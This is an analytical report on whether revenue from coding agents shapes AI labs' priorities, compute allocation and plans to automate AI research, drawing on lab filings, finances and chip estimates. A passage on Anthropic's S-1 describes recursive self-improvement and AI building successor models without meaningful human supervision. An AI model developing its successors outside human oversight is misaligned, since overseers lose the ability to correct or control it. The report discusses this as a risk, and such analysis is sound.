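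OpenAI's enterprise run-rate grew 107% in the third quarter, against 77% for the company as a whole. Enterprise sales supplied more than half of the quarter's growth if they made up at least 36% of the run-rate when the quarter began. But enterprise sales include ChatGPT accounts for office staff as well as agents, and OpenAI's business customers are less concentrated in software than Claude's. UncoverAlpha found that software companies were 2.3 times as likely to use only Claude as to use only OpenAI's products, while OpenAI led in marketing, advertising, real estate and business consulting.

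Willison argues that with coding and general-purpose agents, both labs have finally found a product people will pay well for. As evidence, he notes that in April 2026 both released new models at higher API prices and stopped giving enterprise customers steep discounts. Sellers usually raise prices when demand is strong, so his inference is reasonable, but price increases don't show how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from agents. According to Sacra, OpenAI has since cut API prices aggressively to compete for developers.

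Customer counts don't settle the matter either. In April Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The CostHawk post gives Anthropic 34% and OpenAI 32% in Ramp's data, but calls the first figure a share of spending and the second a share of subscriptions, which are different measures. A count of customers also gives a firm with one $20 account the same weight as Uber. In CostHawk's own data, Anthropic accounts for 89% of the tokens tracked at companies. A vendor's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and the gap between 34% and 89% is a good reason to check whom a market-share figure covers before using it.

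The first premise is unproven for OpenAI. It was probably false in early 2026, because consumer subscriptions were so large, but it may have become true in the third quarter if agents drove the rise in enterprise sales.

### Google, Microsoft and Cursor

Google offers a coding agent called Antigravity, and its Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, which gives no revenue figures for either. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and it builds Gemini into products people already use, such as Search, Android and its office software. Better AI can protect that business even when Google doesn't sell the AI separately. Google also resells Claude and supplies computing power to Anthropic, so it profits from programmers who don't use Gemini.

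GitHub Copilot is among the most widely used coding tools, but Microsoft is a much larger company that earns most of its revenue from cloud services and office software. When a customer pays Microsoft for Copilot, part of the money may go to the lab whose model the tool uses. If a programmer pays $20 for a coding tool and the toolmaker pays $12 of it to Anthropic, the toolmaker reports $20 of revenue and Anthropic reports $12, although the customer spent only $20. Adding the sales of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code would therefore overstate the size of the coding market.

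Cursor sells little except help with code, so nearly all its growth comes from coding. That growth doesn't show whether coding brings in most of a general-purpose lab's revenue.

| Company | Revenue mix | Main coding product | Do coding and office agents supply most of the growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 79% usage fees, 21% subscriptions (January to September 2026) | Claude Code, run-rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026 | Probably |
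| OpenAI | Consumer subscriptions roughly 30–60% in early 2026; enterprise sales growing faster | Codex, 5 million weekly users in June 2026 | Unproven |
| Google | Mostly advertising | Antigravity | Unlikely for the company as a whole |
| Microsoft | Mostly cloud services and office software | GitHub Copilot | Unlikely for the company as a whole |
| Cursor | Almost all coding | Cursor | Yes, by definition |

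### Automation outside software

There is much less evidence about revenue from workflow automation than from coding. Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork reads files, opens applications and carries out multi-step business tasks without showing the user any code. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point."

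Adoption figures don't measure revenue, but a comparison with Claude Code gives a sense of scale. Claude Code had run-rate revenue of about $1 billion in November 2025, nine months after its preview. At the same pace, Cowork would have reached a $1 billion run-rate in October 2026, a little over 1% of Anthropic's total. Cowork could have earned several times as much and still been a small part of the business.

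Spending by office staff supports the same conclusion. Claude Enterprise users without Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month in a quarter when Cowork had been out for at least six months. The accounting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, one of the largest office deployments. If each of them spent $75 a month, Anthropic would receive $423 million a year, about half a percent of its October run-rate.

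Individual projects can still save customers a lot of time. Sacra reports that the consulting firm PwC used Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Such savings might lead companies to buy more, but they don't measure what companies pay. Scientific work is further behind as a source of revenue. In September, about 950 Anthropic agents used 210 million tokens to search biological data for 21 hours. Even if every token had been Fable output at $50 per million, a customer would have paid about $10,500.

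Selling office tools can also cost a lab revenue. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic might therefore earn more from its own legal product while losing API revenue from legal software companies.

Investors are betting that office work will follow coding as a source of revenue. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, describes Anthropic's goal as millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks. The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* reported in November that Anthropic still needed to show it could expand in other fields as quickly as it had in coding, and that its early efforts had met with some success and steep challenges.

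Workflow automation outside software development may bring in larger sums through the API, where usage is billed by the token whether it comes from an insurer's claims software or a programmer's code editor. It could therefore already be a substantial business, but no published figure shows that it is. Separating it from other uses may become harder, because in September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat app, so one subscription now covers both quick questions and automated tasks.

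## Whether revenue changes what labs choose to work on

A lab that gets most of its growth from coding agents could still spend the money on other work, so decisions in which it gave something up are a better guide to its priorities than its sources of revenue. OpenAI made two such decisions in about four months. In December 2025 it put its consumer chatbot ahead of other projects, and in March 2026 it put coding tools and business customers first.

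### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

OpenAI announced many products in 2025, including the Sora video generator, the Atlas web browser, shopping features in ChatGPT and a hardware device built with the designer Jony Ive (The Decoder, *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared this approach to betting on a series of start-ups inside the company. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that the strategy was hard to follow and that managers often moved computing power between teams at short notice. An agent that operated a web browser reportedly lost most of its users because they did not know what it was for.

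Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced a change of direction at a company-wide meeting in March 2026. She warned that "side quests" were distracting OpenAI at a moment it must not waste, according to a Journal report summarised in Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers*. She wanted the company to "nail productivity", particularly for business customers, and called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were still deciding what to cut.

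According to The Decoder, Anthropic's rise was the immediate trigger. Anthropic had pursued far fewer products than OpenAI, concentrating on code and business customers and choosing not to generate audio, images or video. Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion the month before. OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, had also grown to more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January, so OpenAI could see the demand in its own usage data before Simo spoke.

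Later that month OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app had reached first place in Apple's App Store after its launch in September 2025, but usage then flattened. Early reports said OpenAI would move video generation into ChatGPT. The company decided against that too, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*.

Some of OpenAI's side projects survived. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* notes that an "adult mode" for ChatGPT was still going ahead in mid-March despite technical setbacks and internal controversy. The Information reports that Altman quickly denied rumours that OpenAI might close its hardware operation. It also reports that OpenAI had retreated from shopping a couple of weeks before Simo's remarks became public.

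| Project | What OpenAI did with it around March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sora app | Announced its closure |
| Video generation in ChatGPT | Dropped the plan |
| Shopping in ChatGPT | Kept product browsing, moved away from handling purchases |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Continued testing in the free and cheap versions |
| Hardware device | Kept it, with no shipments before February 2027 |
| Codex | Released a refreshed app |
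| Frontier, a platform for business agents | Signed up consulting and private equity firms to help spread it |

The closure of Sora is weak evidence on its own, because a company with no interest in coding might have closed it for any of several reasons. The app used a lot of computing power, lost money and had stopped growing. Experts on faked video had complained about it, as had the estates of celebrities whose likenesses users had copied. The rest of the table is more informative, because OpenAI cut some consumer projects but kept others that might earn money, such as advertising. That pattern fits a company that follows expected revenue from both businesses and consumers.

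OpenAI turned toward enterprise customers and coding tools, a market where a rival was doing better, even though most of its own revenue came from consumers. Friar, its finance chief, said enterprise customers accounted for about 40% of revenue in early 2026, which left about 60% for consumers. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Tech Brew that enterprise customers offer larger and more predictable revenue, and that buyers of coding tools can see the return more clearly. Expected revenue can therefore influence a lab's priorities even if the lab has not yet sold any coding agents.

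OpenAI had also changed direction after an earlier commercial success. Its first commercial product, in 2020, was an API for developers and businesses, and it launched its first coding tool, also called Codex, in 2021. ChatGPT's unexpected popularity in late 2022 drew the company toward consumers. The 2026 refocus was partly a return to its original market. Both changes came after a company had shown that people would buy the product.

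It is harder to tell how much the refocus affected research. OpenAI closed Sora, a consumer app run by a team in its research department, but has not published how much computing power this freed or which teams received it. Some of it may have gone to training better coding models, some to serving Codex users and some to other work.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Three months before Simo's meeting, Altman had declared an emergency over a different product. He told staff in an internal memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve the chatbot. Nolan (2025), in *Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*, reports that the company faced growing pressure from Google's Gemini models. The latest Gemini release had just topped the leaderboards that rank AI models.

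Delaying advertising to protect its chatbot may have been the more profitable choice for OpenAI. Suppose that a three-month delay cost the company $100 million in advertising revenue, but that a worse chatbot would have driven away 5% of 50 million subscribers who pay $20 a month. Losing those subscribers would have cost $600 million a year, so the delay would have made financial sense even without considering research or prestige. These figures are illustrative, because OpenAI has not said what it expected to lose in either case.

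Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer at the time, described the code red as a way of "forcing company focus" and as standard practice at many businesses. In the same talk, he said OpenAI was still pushing for enterprise adoption, but acknowledged that it lacked tools between ChatGPT for staff and the API for developers, such as coding assistants that employees direct and that draw on the organisation's own code. OpenAI's managers therefore knew about the coding market in December and still put the chatbot first.

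It is unclear how much the December order changed. Tech Brew observes that OpenAI seemed to keep launching new projects at the same pace afterwards. An announcement to staff is easy to make, so it is weaker evidence of a lab's priorities than closing a product. The March refocus is stronger evidence because OpenAI followed it with cuts.

OpenAI favoured different customers in the two episodes, and its mix of revenue can't have changed enough in three months to explain the difference. In both cases a rival had moved ahead, Google in December and Anthropic in March, and Simo used the phrase "code red" again. A rival's lead worries managers partly because customers might leave, so the effects of competition and revenue are hard to separate here. But OpenAI's decision to put its chatbot ahead of coding in December is hard to reconcile with the view that coding revenue has a steady influence on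 a lab's priorities.

### How money reaches the research teams

Company strategy affects research only by changing what researchers use or do, and computing power is the quickest of these to move. A manager can reassign a cluster of chips in a day, as OpenAI's employees complained, while retraining a team of video researchers takes months. The best documented example is the closure of Sora, which Axios describes as a way for OpenAI to save computing power when demand for it was higher than ever.

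Hiring is slower, but its effects last longer. In February 2026, a month before Simo's speech, OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. Axios takes this as a sign of OpenAI's turn toward agents. Anthropic's purchase of Bun in December 2025 was more directly linked to sales. Claude Code depends on Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic announced the deal together with the news that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had reached $1 billion. A lab that earns that much from a product has a strong reason to own the software it depends on. But Bun's engineers improve Claude Code more than the model, so the purchase is weak evidence about Anthropic's research priorities.

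The training tasks a lab buys affect its models. After a model has learned from a large body of text, labs train it further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A coding task might include a copy of a real program with a fault in it, an instruction to repair the fault, and a set of hidden tests. Engineers call this setup an environment. The model tries many times, the tests run automatically on each attempt, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that passed. If a lab buys ten thousand environments about software and ten about poetry, its next model will improve much more at software.

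In September 2025, TechCrunch relayed a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, so that its AI could learn a banker's routine work. That project was aimed at paid office automation and has no obvious use in AI research. The suppliers also depend on the labs. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training tasks, owes its fast growth to the biggest AI companies, according to documents seen by The Information.

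Labs may also spend heavily on coding tasks because code is easy to check. A computer can test a program but can't reliably judge a short story, so code is convenient for this kind of training whether or not anyone pays for the result. Mathematics is also easy to check but has far fewer customers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both trained models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is evidence against the idea that labs train only for paying demand. The bankers' spreadsheets are better evidence than the coding tasks that paying demand shapes training, because financial models are expensive to produce and hard to grade, and OpenAI bought them anyway.

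Investors can also influence a lab before it goes public, since they may prefer predictable income and dislike lawsuits. Axios argues that closing Sora removed copyright and safety risks ahead of a possible OpenAI share offering, and that OpenAI was testing advertisements partly to impress potential investors. Both are a journalist's inferences about motive. OpenAI's documented actions are consistent with them, but a shortage of chips could also explain those actions.

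Anthropic has partly protected itself from shareholder pressure. According to the cover of its S-1, a single special share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally chooses the majority of the board. Outside investors therefore can't vote to close a research team, but they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Anthropic may also need much more money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash and short-term investments at the middle of the year. Anthropic would have to meet these commitments from future sales or new funding, which may constrain managers more than a shareholder vote would.

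Labs sometimes turn revenue away. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Department of War then designated Anthropic a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases. The company accepted this commercial risk to limit how customers use its models, so the case doesn't show whether it would also give up sales to protect a line of research.

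### Plans to automate research before the money came

OpenAI's two emergencies were about products. If labs had always intended to automate AI research, it would be hard to believe that coding revenue also draws them toward it.

The ambition to have AI design better AI is older than any of these companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated a small part of that work by training one neural network to propose designs for others. The system built and tested each design, then used its score to improve the first network's later proposals. It used 800 graphics processors at a time. Google had no coding agent to sell and ran the project as research.

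Anthropic's 2023 fundraising documents show an early version of its commercial plan. In April, less than a month after Claude went on sale, TechCrunch reported that the company was seeking up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, and that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

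These documents only partly support the rival explanation. They mention "AI self-teaching", which sounds like research automation, but TechCrunch connected the phrase to constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This replaces some human feedback during training, but the model doesn't choose experiments or build a successor. The prediction about an uncatchable lead is closer to the later idea because it treats AI development as a race that somebody can win permanently. The documents were also a pitch for $5 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to describe the prize as enormous. They do show that Anthropic intended to automate office work and feared being left behind about two years before it released Claude Code.

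In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making models behave as intended. Coding tools at the time, such as GitHub Copilot, completed lines of code but could not run experiments. So one of the best-known early plans to automate AI research was for safety research, and customers had not asked for it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left.

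In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned that the company might "totally fail" to reach these goals. Consumers supplied much of OpenAI's revenue at the time, and the company did not refocus on coding until almost five months later. But Claude Code had been on general sale since May, so OpenAI could already see that agents with the same skills would sell.

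It is hard to judge whether the September 2026 goal was met, because Altman gave a deadline and an amount of hardware but no test that an outsider could apply. An agent that takes a researcher's instruction, edits the training code and returns the results the next morning might count as an intern, and agents could already do much of that in early 2026. A stricter definition might also require it to notice on its own that the experiment was badly designed. The 2028 goal is somewhat clearer, since Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the AI researcher as a system that could complete larger research projects autonomously.

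Labs with little or no coding revenue have also pursued research automation. Google DeepMind, whose parent company earns most of its revenue from advertising, presented AlphaEvolve in May 2025. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The saving is small, but it came from AI improving the process used to build AI.

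Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released a system called The AI Scientist in August 2024. It proposed an idea in machine learning, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote a paper on the results, for about $15 per paper. Ricursive Intelligence, founded in 2025 by the former Google researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, uses AI to design chips that could then run better AI. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has no product and has not announced a plan to automate research. It says its business model leaves it "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, so a lab can raise billions without any customers.

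These examples show that labs can pursue the goal without coding revenue, though such revenue may still have a large effect on the scale of the work. Google could fund the work from a very profitable business. Sakana's early system relied on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which other labs had developed and sold. A small company can build an automated researcher cheaply only because a larger one has already trained the model.

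### "Closing the loop" in Anthropic's filing

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's S-1 makes "closing the loop" the core business plan. He equates this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If he is right, the company's commercial position depends on automating research, and the research goal drives revenue more than the reverse.

The filing partly supports this. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic writes that its models already produce much of its code and do some of its research, including safety work, and that both shares are growing. The company has therefore told investors, under legal liability, that it already uses AI to develop AI. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) quotes the amended filing of 2 November, in which Anthropic also warns that future models may soon produce "dramatically accelerated progress attributable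 to AI". That phrase is a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had not judged any current model to have reached it.

Other sentences in the same amendment fit Mowshowitz's summary less well. Anthropic writes that it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of models with full autonomy and no meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. If its plan were a fully closed loop, Anthropic would be telling investors that it doesn't expect to be able to carry out that plan safely. The company is also considering policy changes that would keep humans in control.

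The two statements are compatible if "closing the loop" means something short of full autonomy. For example, a lab's agents might write the code, run the experiments and draft the analysis, while twenty people choose the directions and approve each new model. That lab might do research several times faster than one without agents, and might well beat its rivals, but humans would still be part of the loop. On this reading, Anthropic is betting its business on heavy automation. Mowshowitz's shorthand, "recursive self-improvement", suggests more complete automation than the amendment describes.

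Anthropic made these warnings in its risk factors, the part of a filing where companies list what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Such lists lean toward possible harms and rarely describe strategy in full, so the absence of a plan there proves little. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amendment, gives the sceptics' view that a filing is also an advertisement and that a company selling shares gains from sounding close to a breakthrough. But the amendment also includes an unflattering admission that Anthropic has in the past failed to notice promptly when its own research sped up a great deal, and that it may do so again.

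Anthropic's public position on slowing down points to concern about rivals more than about customers. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted its draft S-1. Three days later it published the essay on AI that builds itself, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic will unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will limit the pace of its most advanced models only if the whole industry does the same. He also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A pause by every lab would still reduce Anthropic's sales, so its readiness to accept a shared pause but not a lone one suggests that it fears falling behind rivals more than losing income. However, Anthropic also risks little by calling for a pause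 that nobody expects to happen.

### Three readings of the same record

Labs probably did not decide to automate AI research because coding agents sold well. OpenAI named an automated researcher as a goal in 2023, and Google was automating pieces of the work in 2016, long before anyone earned billions from agents. Revenue could still have motivated a company that entered the field later, after seeing what Claude Code earned.

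The evidence better supports the view that revenue speeds up a goal the labs already held. Sales pay for chips and lead labs to buy training tasks that push models toward software, which is also useful in research. If so, research automation should slow when sales do. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, yet in November the company still expected that its research might soon accelerate. This is a weak test because Anthropic's revenue was still rising and it had more than $130 billion to spend.

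Competition explains the timing of decisions better than either. Both of OpenAI's changes of direction followed a rival's success, and Mowshowitz's version of the Anthropic plan is about beating other labs. But it doesn't explain why the labs compete over coding in particular. OpenAI could have responded to Anthropic's rise by building a better video generator, a product Anthropic didn't offer, but it chose code because businesses were paying for it.

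The second premise, that revenue steers what labs work on, therefore holds for products and for the skills that labs train first. It is much weaker for the decision to automate AI research, because labs had that ambition before the revenue and much of the urgency comes from competition with rivals. The most useful evidence would come from a lab that lost its coding customers and had to decide whether to keep funding automated research, but no large lab has yet been in that position.

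## Whether serving customers pays for research or takes its computing power

A lab's sales pay for chips, but a chip answering a customer's request can't run an experiment at the same time. So selling more coding agents can leave the lab's researchers with more computing power or less, depending on how much profit each chip earns, how soon new chips arrive and how much money investors will put in.

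### What a serving chip pays for

Suppose a lab rents chips for $2 an hour each and serves customers at a gross margin of 70%, which here means that computing costs take up 30% of sales. Each chip used to serve customers brings in $6.67 an hour. After its rent, $4.67 is left, enough to rent 2.3 more chips for research. At a gross margin of m, the revenue from one chip covers its own rent and that of m ÷ (1 − m) others. At a margin of zero, revenue covers only the chips that serve customers. Below zero, the lab has to subsidise customers with money it could have spent on research.

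When the margin is high, small changes in it therefore have a large effect on how many research chips a lab can pay for. In May 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70%, and it later put the margin on the Opus 4.8 model above 85%, according to R&D World. At a 38% margin, the profit from one serving chip pays for about 0.6 research chips, and at 85% it pays for 5.7. Real labs can pay for fewer because salaries, sales costs and the cloud companies' share come out of the same profit.

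The profit helps researchers only once there are more chips to rent. If a lab has 1,000 chips, can't get more for 18 months and moves 100 from research to customers, its researchers have 100 fewer chips for that whole period, however high the profit margin. Waiting times vary a lot. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that it took about three months to put delivered chips into use, and later cut this to weeks. A new site takes much longer. In July 2026 the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a lease to Anthropic for a site in Kentucky, which it will hand over between late 2027 and early 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

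Investors can pay for research before customers do. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion through financing in the first half of 2026 and generated $3.9 billion of cash from its operations, according to Parekh. A lab in that position doesn't need today's sales to rent more research chips. But it can't rent chips that haven't been installed yet, so customers compete most directly with researchers for computing power when a lab has plenty of money and chips are scarce.

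### How much computing power each lab uses

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used to build AI, has estimated how much computing power five leading American developers had at the end of 2025. It counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, so a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100 counts as two. The totals in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

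| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Split between research and serving in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Roughly even |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Not reported |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Not reported |
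| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Not reported |

The OpenAI estimate is among the better supported, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works out which Nvidia chips that much power would run, based on what Nvidia was selling at the time. Because some inputs are uncertain, such as whether OpenAI's figure includes cooling, Epoch AI draws each input at random from a plausible range and repeats the calculation many times. It reports the middle result and a range that contains 90% of the results. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

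The other estimates depend on weaker evidence. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reasons to skew that number. Anthropic's reported cloud bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Google and Meta own far more chips than their labs use, and Epoch AI had to guess the labs' shares. It calls its figure for Meta "pretty rough".

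Epoch AI also counted the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their own clients, since Anthropic pays for them. It left out the equivalent chips for OpenAI, which did not pay for them in 2025. The chips Microsoft uses this way could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If they do, and all of them ran inference, counting them would change OpenAI's split from even to about 40% research and 60% serving. But OpenAI doesn't control those chips, so it couldn't have given them to its researchers.

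The share of OpenAI's computing power used for research fell from 2024 to 2025 as the share used to serve customers rose, but researchers had more computing power than ever. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research computing in 2025, more than its entire cloud bill of $6.8 billion the year before, and newer chips did more work for each dollar.

Epoch AI's earlier work found that most of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and that other labs follow the same pattern. An agent that designs and runs experiments would therefore work in the area that uses the most research computing power.

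### OpenAI's accounts and Anthropic's

Investors paid for most of OpenAI's growth in research computing. OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its costs in 2025, while Anthropic's covered about 96% of its costs in the first half of 2026.

| | OpenAI, full year 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Operating costs | $34 billion | about $17 billion |
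| Operating loss | $20.92 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Research and development | $19 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Research and development as a share of costs | 56% | 57% |
| Research and development as a share of revenue | 145% | 60% |

The periods differ, and Anthropic's gross booking of cloud sales raises its revenue and costs by the same amount, which barely affects the comparison.

Research and development took almost the same share of costs at both companies. If Anthropic kept up its pace for a full year, it would spend $19.4 billion on research and development, close to OpenAI's total for 2025. One company paid for that research mainly with investors' money and the other mainly with customers' money. A lab can therefore fund a research budget of this size through strong sales, or without them as long as investors keep providing money.

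Anthropic's net loss for the half year was far larger, at $80.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. That part of the loss used no cash, so it didn't reduce what Anthropic could spend on research.

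Anthropic made its first profit in the second quarter of 2026, an operating profit of $974 million, according to Parekh. It then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which Rijo linked to $5 billion of short-term computing. Between the two quarters, total spending on computing and infrastructure rose by more than three-quarters, from $5.6 billion to nearly $10 billion, based on Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Revenue grew by 47%, or about $5.4 billion, so the extra spending of about $4.4 billion equaled roughly four-fifths of the new revenue. The totals don't separate chips for customers from chips for research.

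### What "research and development" includes

A lab's research and development spending covers more than computing for research. Of the $19 billion OpenAI spent in this category, about $8 billion went on computing. The rest would include researchers' pay, part of it in shares, and purchased data. It also includes product development, so redesigning the Codex menus can add to the total as much as studying how models learn.

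Anthropic's $9.7 billion is almost certainly its total research and development expense, including staff pay. Herrera and Kahn describe all of it as computing and infrastructure for future models, but the company's total for computing and infrastructure, including what went to serving customers, was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

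The two totals still allow a rough estimate of the split. Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion. If all of that was computing, the other $6.5 billion, or 73%, went to something other than paid inference, probably mostly research and training, though some may have gone to serving free Claude users. The same figures imply a gross margin of about 85%, in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate for Opus 4.8.

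Neither company's accounts identify the research that the money paid for. A $50 million training experiment costs the same whether it teaches a model to write faster code or to admit its mistakes, so working out the division between safety and capability work requires other evidence. The accounts also can't separate work by people from work by AI. If a researcher spends a week setting up 200 experiments, the lab records a week's pay and the cost of the chips, whereas if an agent sets them up overnight, the lab records the cost of the chips, a little more inference and almost no pay.

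Heavy automation should shift spending from staff pay to computing, but so do many other things. Computing made up about 42% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, and perhaps two-thirds of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's share might be higher because it relies more on agents, or because it has fewer staff, runs larger training experiments or pays more for chips. Epoch AI couldn't separate staff costs from the rest of Anthropic's 2025 spending, so even the simplest test of whether automation is causing this shift needs better data.

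### The shortage of spring 2026

Anthropic entered 2026 deliberately cautious about buying chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and in February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than others. Its run-rate revenue then more than tripled in about three months. taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand, while OpenAI was promoting its larger supply of computing power to investors.

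Other buyers were short of chips too. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on equipment and buildings during the year and still not have enough computing power to meet demand. By May, an hour on an AI chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

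Anthropic responded by renting whatever computing capacity it could get. In April it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, but much of that capacity would take years to arrive. It then rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by SpaceX, the parent company of the lab SpaceXAI. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for Colossus 1 and part of a neighbouring site. That is more than twice its reported cloud bill for 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

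With demand this far ahead of supply, Anthropic could turn customers away, charge them more, take chips from researchers or pay extra for new capacity. It paid extra, and in April it also raised prices. Parekh describes the shortage as "throttling growth", which suggests customers didn't get everything they wanted.

 There seems to be no public report of a research team losing its chips to customers that spring.

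The S-1 allows a rough check. Herrera and Kahn report that the cost of serving customers rose 135% from the first half of 2025, and Parekh gives enough quarterly data to work out total computing costs for both periods.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing and infrastructure | about $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
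| Everything else, mostly research and training | about $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Everything else as a share of the total | about 56% | about 73% |

Over the year, spending on inference for customers slightly more than doubled, while spending on other computing grew about fivefold, so research gained much more than serving did. This comparison treats the entire cost of serving customers as computing, and a half-year total might not show a few weeks in April when researchers had to wait. Even so, the figures fit poorly with the idea that coding customers crowded out Anthropic's research.

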